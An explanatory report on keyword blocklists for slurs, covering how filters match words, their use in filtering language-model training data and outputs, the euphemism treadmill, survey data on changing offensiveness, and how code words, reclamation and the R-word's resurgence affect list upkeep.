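# Keyword blocklists for slurs: how fast they go out of date and how to keep them current

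## How keyword filters work and where language models use them

A keyword blocklist is a list of words and phrases, and software removes, blocks or flags any text that contains one of them. Online platforms use blocklists to keep abuse out of posts and usernames. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to filter the text their models learn from and to screen what users type and what the models write back. Blocklists are cheap to run and easy to understand. But people coin new insults, old insults lose their force, and some groups adopt words that others once used against them, so a list that nobody revises starts to miss new abuse and remove harmless speech.

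A slur is a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic group or disabled people. A pejorative is any word that expresses contempt or disapproval, whether or not it targets a group, so "jerk" is a pejorative but not a slur. Blocklists often include both, along with sexual words that don't derogate anyone.

### From text to match

A filter first normalises the text, converting different ways of writing a word to a single form. It typically turns capitals into lower case, replaces variant characters with standard ones and splits the text into words.

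The filter then looks for the listed words. Substring matching finds the letters anywhere, even inside a longer word, while whole-word matching finds them only where there is a space or punctuation mark on either side. Substring matching catches compounds and endings that nobody thought to list, but it also catches unrelated words that happen to contain the same letters. Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters*, a post on a programming blog, reprints a sentence from an old computer club's web archive in which Apple had made a "clbuttic mistake". Some program had evidently replaced "ass" with "butt" wherever it occurred, including in "classic". Whole-word matching avoids this error but misses plurals that aren't on the list, and it works poorly in German, where compounds are written as single words.

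A developer can use both whole-word and substring matching. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns web crawls into training text and checks each page's address against three lists of bad words. Words on the "strict" list count only when hyphens or full stops separate them from the surrounding text. Words on the "hard" list count anywhere in the address, and words on the "soft" list count only when two of them occur together. On a sample from a 2025 crawl, the strict rule removed 343 pages, the hard rule 2,545 and the soft rule 396, very few compared with the 37.9 million pages that survived the whole pipeline. The lists also contain different words, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the hard rule's extra removals are due to substring matching.

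The developer also has to decide whether the filter acts on a single match, a higher number of matches, or only when matches make up a certain share of the words. The filter can then delete the text, block a message before anyone receives it, or flag it for a person to check. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports the moderators of independent social networks, suggests either restricting or flagging. It adds that a sign-up system could refuse a listed username or limit the account until a moderator approves it.

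### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of abusive messages that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are abusive, and a filter flags 120 messages, of which 80 are abusive. Recall is 80/100, or 80%, because the filter misses 20 abusive messages. Precision is 80/120, or about 67%, because 40 of the flagged messages are harmless.

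Precision and recall are each easy to raise if the other doesn't matter. A filter that flagged all 1,000 messages would have 100% recall but 10% precision. If the list contained only one unmistakable slur, the filter might have near-perfect precision but miss almost all the messages it should catch. Adding words to a list usually raises recall somewhat and lowers precision somewhat.

Precision and recall depend on the messages as much as on the list. If abusers use different words next year, an unchanged list's recall will fall. Recall is also harder to measure. A moderator can estimate precision by reading the messages that the filter caught, but estimating recall requires searching for abuse among the messages that it let through.

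### Selecting pretraining data

Developers and researchers use word lists to select training text for a language model, to check the prompts a finished model receives and the answers it writes, and to pick posts for training a smaller moderation model.

Pretraining data is the large body of text from which a language model first learns. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web, and developers discard most of the raw text. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open language model, started with 252.6 billion documents and kept 38.7 billion. Looking up words takes far less computation than running a model over every page, which matters at that scale. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, give this as their reason for putting rules and word lists early in the pipeline for ELMOD, a small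 German and English model for mobile phones.

The best-known list in this work, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), was first used by the stock-image company Shutterstock to filter suggestions from its search box and recommendation engine. Shutterstock's test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?", and the company conceded that the answer is subjective and varies with culture, language and geography. The test is sensible for a search box but poor for identifying abuse, since a sexual or anatomical term can be an awkward suggestion to a stranger and an ordinary word in a medical article.

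Shutterstock invited the public to add words to its list, particularly in languages other than English, but coverage is uneven across the 28 language versions, which include Klingon. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) used the list to search a model's training data for derogatory language, and counted 403 entries for English, 168 for Italian, 91 for French and 66 for German. Filipino has 14 entries, fewer than the 37 for Esperanto, an invented language with hardly any native speakers.

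Google researchers brought the list into language modelling in 2019, when they built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from that April's Common Crawl. They dropped every page that contained any word on the list (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this filter and found that it cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. C4 was used to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, which Dodge and colleagues counted among the largest English language models of the time.

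Some later developers used data that had already been filtered with the list, without applying it themselves. *RedPajama* (2024), which includes an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, notes that LLaMA's corpus contained C4. Shutterstock's choices had therefore shaped part of that corpus before Meta's team did its own filtering.

Others ran the list, or a filter modelled on C4's, over new crawls, but they disagreed about how many matches should count. The second version of *RedPajama*, with 113 billion documents, records the number of matches in each document and lets users decide which documents to remove. eBay's developers used those counts to keep documents with fewer than five matches, according to *LiLiuM* (2024). *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers used the same corpus but followed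 C4 in removing documents with toxic words. For Llama 3, Meta used C4-style counts of "dirty words" to find adult websites that its domain blocklists had missed.

Developers still apply keyword lists to training text in 2026. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists dictionaries of toxic keywords as a popular way to filter it. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of the web corpus FineWeb2, mentions that the corpus comes with flags for matches against a profanity list.

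ELMOD's filter uses Shutterstock's German and English lists. Gold and colleagues wanted to keep documents with only an isolated profanity, so they delete a document only when listed words make up more than 0.5% of its text. A 1,000-word article with five listed words is kept. In a text of under 200 words, a single match exceeds the limit, so the rule works exactly as C4's did.

In its last stage of development, *FLUX* dropped the C4 word filter altogether and added six rules that delete individual lines of unwanted text. The corpus grew from 21.0 billion to 27.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average benchmark score of a small model trained on it rose from 44.68 to 45.45. Rules that delete lines can't add text, so the extra tokens presumably came from dropping the word filter. Either change could have raised the score.

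The Shutterstock list that all these projects borrowed has probably changed little since 2020. The copyright notice in its README runs from 2012 to 2020, which is only rough evidence of when anyone last made a substantive change, but other users of the list have also noticed the lack of upkeep. The compiler of *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor named after the original's initials, started it because the original "is not maintained anymore". *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of the vocabularies into which language models split text, combined the list's 403 English words with a rival list of 958, partly because the rival had "more recent sustained activity". ELMOD's developers used the Shutterstock list to filter web pages from as late as March 2025.

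The rival list is less of an alternative than its size suggests, because it contains all but seven of Shutterstock's entries. Together, the two lists have 965 different words. *LDNOOBW V2* is far larger, with over 50,000 words in 75 languages and 12,996 entries for English alone, though much of the growth in English comes from spelling variants. Its compiler merged lists from around the web, many of them also unmaintained, so its size doesn't guarantee that it is current. The compiler still asks native speakers to review it.

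Lists of web addresses have been better maintained than word lists. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities, whose maintainers update it regularly. Before relying on it, the RefinedWeb team ran it over 832 million pages and inspected by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 times. The team found harmless blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among these entries and removed them from the list. A developer could check a word list in the same way, starting with the few entries that remove the most text.

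### Checking prompts and outputs

A list can also run alongside a finished model. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, was an early example. New York University's *Banned* reports on the 1,170 words that Copilot blocked. Its makers had stored them as hashes, codes that hide the words from a casual reader. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the university, called the method "really just a list of bad words" and thought that some entries served more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

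Language models have improved a lot since then, but companies still sell them with word lists. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform attach their own blocklists, each with up to 10,000 terms, to a language model. Each term is either an exact phrase or a regular expression, which is a pattern that can match many forms of a word. The customer chooses whether the list applies to prompts, to the model's answers or to both. If a prompt contains a listed term, the service returns an error instead of an answer. If the model's answer contains one, the service cuts the answer off at that point. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made list of English profanity.

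In these products, the list supplements a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to detect abusive text. Microsoft describes its default classifiers as "sufficient for most content moderation needs" and offers lists for terms that matter to a particular customer. Customers of its content-checking service can choose whether a match ends the analysis immediately or the classifiers check the text as well.

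A new term takes about five minutes to take effect. The slow part of keeping a list current is noticing that a word has changed and deciding what to do about it, and with a custom list, the customer has to do that work.

### Choosing posts to label

Classifiers need labelled examples, and examples of abuse take a lot of work to collect because abuse is rare in ordinary conversation. If one post in 100 is abusive, a team that labels posts at random has to read about 100,000 of them to find 1,000 abusive ones. To save work, teams usually label only posts that contain words from a blocklist. *LDNOOBW V2* recommends using its lists to build profanity filters with machine learning.

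When a keyword list is used to select the posts that train an abuse classifier, people still decide which of those posts are abusive, so they can label a harmless use of a listed word as harmless. But they seldom see abuse that uses words missing from the list, so the classifier has little chance to learn it. A platform that replaces its keyword list with such a classifier may therefore keep the list's gaps.

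## The euphemism treadmill: why polite replacements become offensive

Some words on today's blocklists were once the polite choice. Linguists call a word's shift towards a worse meaning pejoration and a shift towards a better one amelioration. In the euphemism treadmill, people replace an offensive term with a polite one, then replace that one when it becomes offensive too. Some polite terms follow this pattern but many don't, so maintainers can't rely on today's official vocabulary to predict future blocklist entries.

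### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker named the process in *The Euphemism Treadmill* (1994). The article first appeared in the *New York Times* as "The Game of the Name", and Pinker returned to the idea in his 2002 book *The Blank Slate*. According to Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* entry, Sharon Henderson Taylor had already described a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, the year Taylor published a study of terms for low intelligence in *American Speech*.

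Pinker argues that when people give a concept a new name, "the name becomes colored by the concept", while the concept gains nothing from the name. In his examples, "water closet" gave way to "toilet", a word that had once meant any care of the body, and then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". "Garbage collection" became "sanitation" and later "environmental services". "Negro" gave way to "black" and then to "African-American".

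The argument has three premises:

1. People's attitudes are attitudes to the thing and not to the word for it.
2. A new name takes on those attitudes as people use it.
3. Giving the thing a new name doesn't change the attitudes.

Pinker's argument implies that a polite new name for something people look down on will eventually sound as bad as the old one. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that polite speakers will then look for another name instead of putting up with the tainted one. It doesn't include a timescale for this process.

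The argument also implies that replacements should stop once attitudes improve. Pinker writes that we will know we have achieved equality and mutual respect "when names for minorities ...". Julia Serano (2014), a writer on transgender issues, described an "activist language merry-go-round" before hearing of Pinker's term. She likewise expects it to stop only when trans people no longer face stigma.

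The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge explain in *Forbidden Words* (2006) why a tainted word rarely recovers. Once a word has an offensive sense, speakers avoid its innocent senses too, for fear of being misunderstood, and those senses die out. Pinker's own list includes an exception, "slum", which gave way to "ghetto" and then to "inner city". According to the *Los Angeles Times*, "inner city" was by then giving way to "slum" again.

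### From "idiot" to "intellectual disability"

The usual example of the treadmill is the series of names for intellectual disability. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as grades in a classification of intelligence. Cambridge Blog's *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020) dates "idiot" to the fourteenth century and "imbecile" to the sixteenth. The American psychologist Henry Goddard proposed "moron" in 1910 for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. In that scheme, an imbecile had a mental age of three to seven, and an idiot had a lower one.

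"Moron" is better evidence for the treadmill than "idiot", which ordinary people had used for centuries before doctors gave it a technical definition. Goddard introduced "moron" to English as a clinical term, taking it from a Greek word for "foolish", and it later became an insult.

The main American professional body for intellectual disability has changed its name several times to replace terms that had become offensive. Its founders put "Idiotic and Feeble-Minded Persons" in the name in 1876. Those were compassionate terms at the time, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves*, but they became schoolyard taunts, and by 1933 the organisation had replaced them with "mental deficiency". It changed to "mental retardation" in 1987 and to "intellectual and developmental disabilities" in 2007.

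"Retarded" was itself a euphemism. Styler, a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, found that its frequency in printed books took off around 1950, as it replaced "slow". It was still respectable in 1974, when the US Post Office issued a ten-cent stamp captioned "Retarded Children Can be Helped". Doyle (2012), replying to a mention of the stamp on a linguists' mailing list in *Non-negative 1974 connotation of the word retarded*, recalled when "retarded" was the polite term. Styler estimates from the frequency curve that its negative use began around 1980, but word counts don't show why writers dropped a word. If the date is roughly right, the professional body adopted "mental retardation" several years after the insult had become common.

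The law changed later, in October 2010, when Rosa's Law, named after a girl with Down syndrome, replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in US federal health, education and labour statutes. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual made the same change in 2013. Its 2022 revision puts "intellectual developmental disorder" first and keeps "intellectual disability" in brackets. The World Health Organization's current classification uses "disorders of intellectual development".

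On these dates, "retarded" was a polite word for about 30 years, then both an insult and an official term for another 30. "Intellectual disability" has been in federal law for 16 years. It hasn't become a common insult, but neither had "retarded" by the mid-1960s, so it is too early to say the treadmill has stopped.

### Do all replacements become offensive?

Most of Pinker's examples never became insults. "Toilet" and "bathroom" are still ordinary words, and "undertaker", an example added by Pacific Standard, is just old-fashioned. People replaced these words because they had come to seem too blunt, and no blocklist needs to contain them. The replacements that matter to a blocklist are mostly names for people, because these can be used as taunts, as when a child calls a classmate a moron.

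Even names for groups can last. In 1994, Pinker presented "black", "African-American", "Hispanic" and "Latino" as stages in a continuing series of replacements, but the US government kept "Black or African American" and "Hispanic or Latino" when it revised its standard racial and ethnic categories in 2024. By Pinker's test, 30 years of stable names would be a sign of equality and mutual respect, but few people would say either group has achieved that. A name may also last because the group accepts it, whatever outsiders think of the group.

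"Down syndrome" has lasted even longer. John Langdon Down, the English doctor who first described the condition in the 1860s, called it "mongolism", on the theory that patients resembled Asians. *The Rise and Fall of Mentally Retarded* (2015) retells the story as a case where changing the term made sense. Medical authorities began to adopt "Down syndrome" in the 1960s, and it is still standard. Families and schools have also become far more accepting of people with the condition since then, as Pinker's argument would require. But the new name also removed a false racial theory, and a name that corrects a mistake may well last longer than one that only softens the tone.

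Cases like these show a weakness in the thesis. Its defenders can say that attitudes hadn't improved whenever a name becomes offensive, and that attitudes had improved whenever one stays neutral. To test the thesis, someone would have to measure attitudes to a group separately from the words for it and see which changed first. The history of the disability terms doesn't include those measurements.

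There is some evidence on the individual premises. If attitudes attach to the thing a word names, the word's associations should change when those attitudes do, even if nobody renames the thing. *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution* (2017) describes a model that learns which words appear in similar contexts in each period of a historical collection of texts. Over the years, the words closest to "prostitution" shifted from moral judgement towards concern about a social problem. The example is suggestive but weak evidence, because "prostitution" occurs only about once per period on average and not at all in two thirds of the periods.

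The premise that renaming leaves attitudes alone needs more qualification, because a polite word does soften a sentence, at least for a while. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced euphemisms such as "low-income" with their literal meanings and scored the sentences with a language model trained on tweets. The average score for "offensive" rose by 30.0%, and the score for "not offensive" fell by 6.6%. The model scored only sentences, so the results don't show whether reading "low-income" makes anyone think better of poor people.

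The linguist John McWhorter thinks replacing offensive terms is worthwhile even though the new ones lose their softening effect. In the essay quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the euphemism treadmill*, he calls the treadmill inevitable and healthy, because thought changes more slowly than words and eventually catches up with each new one. Cambridge Blog, however, warns that a new label doesn't necessarily reduce stigma.

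Pinker's argument also doesn't cover what happens to a word after people abandon it. *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), a guide from the British communications regulator Ofcom, grades offensive words as mild, moderate or strong. Of the old clinical terms, "cretin" is mild, "moron" is moderate and "retard" is strong. "Handicapped", "mentally challenged" and "special", all once polite terms, are mild. Doyle remembered the successors of "retarded" as "all of them quickly stigmatized", but the British ratings suggest that this stigma was slight or that it faded. However, participants rated the words without context, and some may have been thinking of the everyday sense of "special".

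"Moron" probably became milder because people forgot its clinical meaning. Someone who calls a careless driver a moron is no longer comparing the driver to a group of patients. In this report's terms, the word has gone from a slur to a general pejorative. A blocklist that treats all discredited medical terms alike will therefore mix words that nearly everyone tolerates with words that nearly everyone condemns.

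### Why slurs offend

Whether a polite replacement becomes offensive, and how suddenly, depends on what makes a slur offensive. Philosophers and linguists disagree about this.

Christopher Hom argues in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (2008) that slurs are offensive because of what they mean. On Hom's account, a slur refers to a group and also means, roughly, that its members deserve certain bad treatment because they have certain bad traits as a result of belonging to the group. This added meaning comes from the prejudices and practices of the surrounding society. A polite replacement is harmless as long as it only refers to the group. It becomes a slur when people's prejudice has become part of its meaning, which should usually happen gradually. If the prejudice and practices disappeared, the slur should lose its derogatory force.

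In *Slurring Words* (2013), Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because using them breaks a prohibition, not because of what they mean. This explains why many people object even to quoting a slur, which makes no claim about anyone. *The Rise and Fall of Mentally Retarded* notes that merely writing the R-word for its own sake may count as a transgression, and that advocacy groups have campaigned against its use. On Anderson and Lepore's view, a polite term could become offensive as soon as people with enough standing, especially members of the group, declared it unacceptable. It is harder to explain why they would prohibit one word and not another, though usually the prohibited word has already hurt people.

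Geoffrey Nunberg argues in *The Social Life of Slurs* (2018) that a slur and its neutral counterpart can mean exactly the same thing, but the slur belongs to the vocabulary of people who despise the group. A speaker who chooses the slur over the neutral word sides with them. A polite term therefore stays polite as long as everybody uses it.

In Nunberg's account, a word can also become offensive because people have replaced it, whereas in Pinker's it is replaced because it has become offensive. When considerate speakers adopt a new term, the people who keep using the old one are increasingly those who don't know about the change or don't care, and the old word starts to suggest indifference or hostility. "Colored" is a plausible example. It was respectable enough in 1909 for the founders of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People to use it in the name, and it now sounds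 insulting in most American speech, although it was never the insult racists favoured most.

"Moron" fits all three theories because its meaning has broadened, nobody prohibits it, and people of every opinion use it. The theories point to different early signs that a polite term is becoming offensive. For Hom's, the sign is how speakers use the word; for Anderson and Lepore's, it is what the group's own organisations say about it; and for Nunberg's, it is who still uses it.

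### How fast public judgements move

The best figures on the speed of change come from New Zealand, where the broadcasting regulator has surveyed the public about offensive words since 1999. The early surveys were face-to-face, and the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *What Not to Swear* (2013) distinguishes them from the online surveys of 2010 and later because people may answer differently when an interviewer is present. The most recent survey, the Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), covered 1,501 adults and gives comparable results back to 2013. The table shows the percentage of people who called a word totally unacceptable in all 12 of the survey's broadcast settings, such as a late-night drama or a radio phone-in. It excludes people who didn't know the word.

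| Word | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The N-word | 61 | 62 | 65 | 70 |
| A common slur for gay men | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| The R-word | 39 | 43 | 45 | 51 |
| "Bitch" | 20 | 25 | 29 | 32 |
| The F-word | 43 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| A blasphemy using Christ's name | 64 | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| "Mental" | – | – | 26 | 20 |

Opposition to the R-word rose by 12 percentage points in 12 years, and half of that rise came after 2021. Opposition to the other slurs in the table changed at a similar pace. The survey has a margin of error of up to 2.5 points, so a difference of less than about 3.5 points between two surveys could be chance. That includes the rise in opposition to the R-word from 43% to 45% between 2018 and 2021, but the rise since 2013 is too large to be chance.

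The change was larger in some settings than in others. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of people who thought it totally or fairly unacceptable to use the R-word rose from 63% to 78% for a breakfast radio host and from 59% to 68% for a song on the radio.

Attitudes have changed unusually quickly since 2021. Of the 26 words in both of the last two surveys, 15 became significantly less acceptable and only "mental" became more acceptable. Unacceptability ratings for two misogynistic words rose by nine points each, which the report tentatively attributes to heated public debate about them, including in parliament. Adults under 30 gave answers close to the national average for most words, so young people replacing old ones can't explain much of the change, and many people must have changed their minds.

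The steady rise in the R-word's figures is hard to explain by meaning alone, because the word was a familiar insult long before 2013 and its meaning has hardly changed since. A growing sense that people mustn't say it, or that only a certain kind of person does, fits the rise better. But disapproval doesn't always reduce use, and the R-word has recently become somewhat more common again as a casual insult.

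British surveys agree that slurs are becoming less acceptable, but they are less useful for measuring how fast. 4RFV's *Offensive Language on TV Remains an Issue* (2000), which covers a joint study by British broadcasting and advertising bodies, reports that the N-word rose from eleventh to fifth in a ranking of severity between 1998 and 2000, while the top three words hardly moved. A word can jump several places on a small change in opinion if its neighbours in the ranking have similar scores, so this rise may exaggerate how quickly attitudes changed. RTS's *Ofcom report reveals changing attitude to racist language* summarises Ofcom's 2016 research, which found less tolerance of discriminatory words than in 2010 and generally more tolerance of swearing.

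Ofcom has also changed its methods between surveys. Its *Attitudes to potentially offensive language and gestures on TV and radio* (2016) involved 248 participants, and 368 people rated the words for Ipsos' 2021 survey, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*. For Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), 4,289 adults took part, and at least 1,000 of them rated each of 183 terms. The 2026 guide rates each word separately for before and after 9pm, so its grades don't correspond exactly to the single grades of 2021. Participants in 2026 thought society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language, broadly as they had five years earlier.

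New Zealanders' objections to most strong swear words, by contrast, fell between 2013 and 2021 and then rose again. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* page describes the latest results as partly reversing a long softening. A maintainer who projected the trend forward from 2021 would have correctly predicted attitudes to slurs but not to blasphemy.

Over longer periods, researchers have to infer attitudes from texts. William Hamilton, Kevin Clark, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky, in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016), did this for 150 years of American English. For each decade, they linked words that appear in similar contexts. They then spread the scores of a few words with known sentiment, such as "good" and "bad", through these links, so that a word close to many positive words scored as positive. More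 than 5% of non-neutral words switched from positive to negative or the reverse. "Lean" became more positive as its meaning moved from weakness towards fitness, and "pathetic", which once described things that stir the emotions, became more negative.

If Shutterstock's 403 English entries changed at that rate, about 20 would reverse in 150 years, or one every seven or eight years. The true rate of relevant change is almost certainly higher, because Hamilton and colleagues counted only complete reversals. A word can go from mildly rude to unsayable, as the R-word nearly has, without having been positive in the period measured. Their figure also leaves out insults people have coined since, because it covers only words that already existed.

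## Other ways words gain or lose offensiveness

The treadmill explains how a polite name for a group becomes an insult, but many words on a blocklist were never polite names for anyone. Offensiveness also changes in five other ways: an ordinary word can gain an insulting sense, someone can coin a new slur, speakers can adopt code words to get past moderators, a targeted group can reclaim a slur, and a discredited word can come back into use. Editing a list handles only some of these changes well.

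### Ordinary words with a new insulting sense

In Britain, "gammon" means cured pork. Since 2017 it has also been an insult for an angry, red-faced, middle-aged white man, usually a supporter of Brexit. The insult became popular that June, after the children's author Ben Davis posted a picture of men in the audience of a BBC political debate and called them a "great wall of gammon". Collins Dictionary shortlisted it for word of the year in 2018. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) point out that the word's meaning went from food to people, its usual topic became politics, and its tone became negative, all at the same time.

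"Snowflake" still means an ice crystal, but around 2016 it also became a common insult for someone the speaker considers too easily upset. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a lexicon of 19 English words that have both a derogatory and a harmless sense.

Blocking "gammon" removes recipes as well as insults, so whether to list it depends on the text. In a crawl of the whole web, most pages with the word are probably about food, so the entry would have very low precision. On a forum about British politics, it might be reasonably precise. "Karen", another word in the HALTT lexicon, is harder still. It is an insult for a demanding white woman, but also a common first name and the name of an ethnic minority in Myanmar, so a filter that blocked it would remove posts by and about that minority.

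The "soft" list in *FLUX* counts a word only when another listed word occurs with it. A rule like this could partly solve the problem. It would avoid flagging most of the recipes, but it would also miss anyone who simply calls a politician a gammon.

### Newly coined slurs

A newly coined word has no older, harmless sense that a filter could flag by mistake. One example is "feminazi", a blend of "feminist" and "Nazi" that the American radio host Rush Limbaugh popularised in the early 1990s. Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, chose it as one of 20 words for finding hateful tweets around the 2016 US presidential election. Their list also contains "libtard", which blends "liberal" with the R-word. Both words attack people for their politics, so one could call them pejoratives rather than slurs, but a newly coined ethnic slur affects a blocklist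 in the same way.

A blocklist misses a newly coined offensive word until someone adds it. After that, the entry should catch the word with few false alarms, unless people quote it often or the targeted group reclaims it. Substring matching can catch some new words before anyone adds them. Matching on "nazi" finds "feminazi", but matching on the R-word doesn't find "libtard", which contains only the R-word's last four letters.

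Nobody seems to have measured how long a coined slur typically takes to spread. Gao and colleagues observe that hateful language changes quickly after a "trigger" event, though they give no figure, and they cite this as a reason why labelled examples lose their value.

New words can also change how models that process whole sentences classify them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage of the same meaning. For six of the 20 models they tested, the replacement changed whether the sentence was classified as hateful more than 10% of the time. The coinages weren't chosen as slurs and included words like "doomscrolling", so the experiment doesn't measure how often models miss new slurs.

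### Code words

People who use code words want sympathisers to understand the meaning and moderators to miss it, whereas people who use an insult like "gammon" usually want everyone to understand.

The best-known campaign of this kind was "Operation Google". In September 2016, Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, was promoting Conversation AI, its software for detecting abusive comments. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan responded by agreeing to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies and products, starting with "Google". They hoped to force Google either to let the abuse through or to block its own name. Within days, people were using the code on Twitter.

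A blocklist without the new words missed this abuse, but adding them would have removed a huge number of ordinary posts about technology. Blocking a code word also gives its users a reason to pick another one, whereas people who use an established slur in anger rarely plan how to avoid the filter.

Newspapers reported on Operation Google within about two weeks, which made the code much less secret. Once everyone recognises a code word, it loses its main advantage, and people may drop it or keep using it as an open insult. If they drop it, an entry that a moderator added in a hurry will keep removing harmless text until someone takes it off the list.

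### Reclaimed slurs

A slur can become less offensive through reclamation, in which members of the targeted group start to use it in a positive or neutral way. "Queer" was a common insult for gay people for much of the twentieth century. In 1990, activists in New York founded Queer Nation, whose members chanted "We're here! We're queer! Get used to it!" Universities now offer courses in queer studies, and many people call themselves queer without meaning to provoke anyone.

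A maintainer can delete a reclaimed word from the blocklist if it has become harmless no matter who uses it. Some reclaimed words are harmless only when members of the group use them, and a word list has no information about who is speaking. Deleting such a word lets abuse through, while keeping it removes the group's own speech, an error that moderation systems often make.

Philosophers explain reclaimed slurs in different ways. Claudia Bianchi argues in *Slurs and Appropriation* (2014) that reclaimed uses are echoes. The speaker repeats the word as a bigot would use it, while making it obvious that they reject the bigot's attitude. Irony works the same way, as when someone caught in a downpour says "lovely weather". On this account, the slur keeps its derogatory meaning, and the listener has to notice that the speaker doesn't endorse it. This is easier when the speaker belongs to the targeted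 group, since few people sincerely despise their own group.

Bianchi's echoic account fits reclaimed slurs in defiant chants better than in course titles such as "queer studies", which students can understand without detecting irony. The account may therefore describe how reclamation starts better than how it ends.

Katherine Ritchie, in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs* (2017), argues that a reclaimed slur has gained a second meaning, something like "we who belong to this group". An outsider can't use the word in that sense, just as a Norwegian can't correctly say "we Swedes". Ritchie's account explains why a word can be friendly from one speaker and insulting from another. It explains less well why a heterosexual lecturer can use the word "queer" when teaching queer studies without offending anyone.

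Robin Jeshion's *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020) distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the slur publicly to show that they aren't ashamed of what it names, and outsiders may eventually use it too. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express solidarity, and it stays off limits to everyone else. Some Black Americans use the N-word this way.

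Bianca Cepollaro and Dan López de Sa argue in *The Successes of Reclamation* (2023) that reclamation can succeed in more than one way. A group that uses a former slur freely among its own members may have achieved its aim, even if the word never becomes neutral when outsiders use it. A blocklist maintainer therefore can't assume that every reclaimed word will eventually become acceptable for everyone to use.

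Jeshion's distinction is the most useful for maintaining a list because it separates words that might come off it from words that probably never will. But some words are in between. Gao and colleagues left "bitch" off their list because it can be a sexist slur, a friendly word, or a word people use about themselves. "Queer" isn't entirely settled either, since bullies still use it and some older gay people dislike it because they remember it as abuse.

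When a slur is being reclaimed, the share of its uses that are hostile matters more for a blocklist than whether the reclamation is complete. Suppose that 95 of every 100 posts containing "queer" on some site are harmless. An entry that removed all 100 would have a precision of 5%, and the maintainer would do better to delete it and rely on a classifier or users' reports to find the five hostile posts.

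### The return of the R-word

A discredited word can come back into common use without becoming respectable. *The return of the r-word* (Perry, 2025) recounts how a 2009 youth summit held by Special Olympics, which organises sport for people with intellectual disabilities, led to a campaign against the R-word. Special Olympics says that more than 780,000 people signed the online pledge. Students who took part eventually reported that people rarely used the word any more, and in 2019 the organisation turned to promoting inclusion more generally.

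By October 2024, disability advocates were saying the word had made a comeback on social media, in politics and in popular culture, according to Disability Scoop's *Resurgence Of ‘R-Word’ Alarms Disability Advocates* (2024).

Two studies by Benton and Peterka-Benton (2025), of Montclair State University, measured use of the slur "retard" on X after prominent people used it. Elon Musk, who owns X, used the word in a reply on 6 January 2025. Over the next two days, posts containing it rose by 207.5%, to about three times the earlier level (*Use of the slur “retard” triples on X*). On 27 November, President Trump used a form of the word about the governor of Minnesota on another network, Truth Social, and posts on X rose by 225.7% in a day (*“R-word” slurs triple on X after Donald Trump’s Thanksgiving post*).

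They counted 312,642 posts from 31 December to 8 January (about 35,000 a day) and 1,129,438 from 27 November to 4 December (about 141,000 a day). The comparison exaggerates the growth in ordinary use, because most of the first period came before Musk's post, while the second began on the day of Trump's.

Benton and Peterka-Benton also write that use of the word never fell back to its earlier level after January 2025. A later, second-hand figure is consistent with this. *Using the R-word is so 2008*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Western Front, cites a Montclair State estimate of 2,000 posts a day in 2020 and 46,000 a day in 2026. If that is right, the word is now far less common than in the week after Trump's post but more common than around the time of Musk's.

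All these counts are imperfect measures of abuse. They include posts that criticised Musk or Trump for using the word, although the most shared and most liked posts in the second study approved of it. The researchers searched for "retard", which is also French for "delay", and they don't mention excluding French posts. Any French posts would inflate the totals but wouldn't explain a threefold jump overnight. X had also relaxed its moderation since Musk bought it, so part of the long-term rise may come from posts that moderators would once have removed.

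A word can become more common without becoming more accepted. New Zealanders' objections to the R-word grew between 2021 and 2025, roughly the years of its comeback on X. Americans may feel differently, but both trends can occur together in any country if a minority uses the word more often while everyone else dislikes it more.

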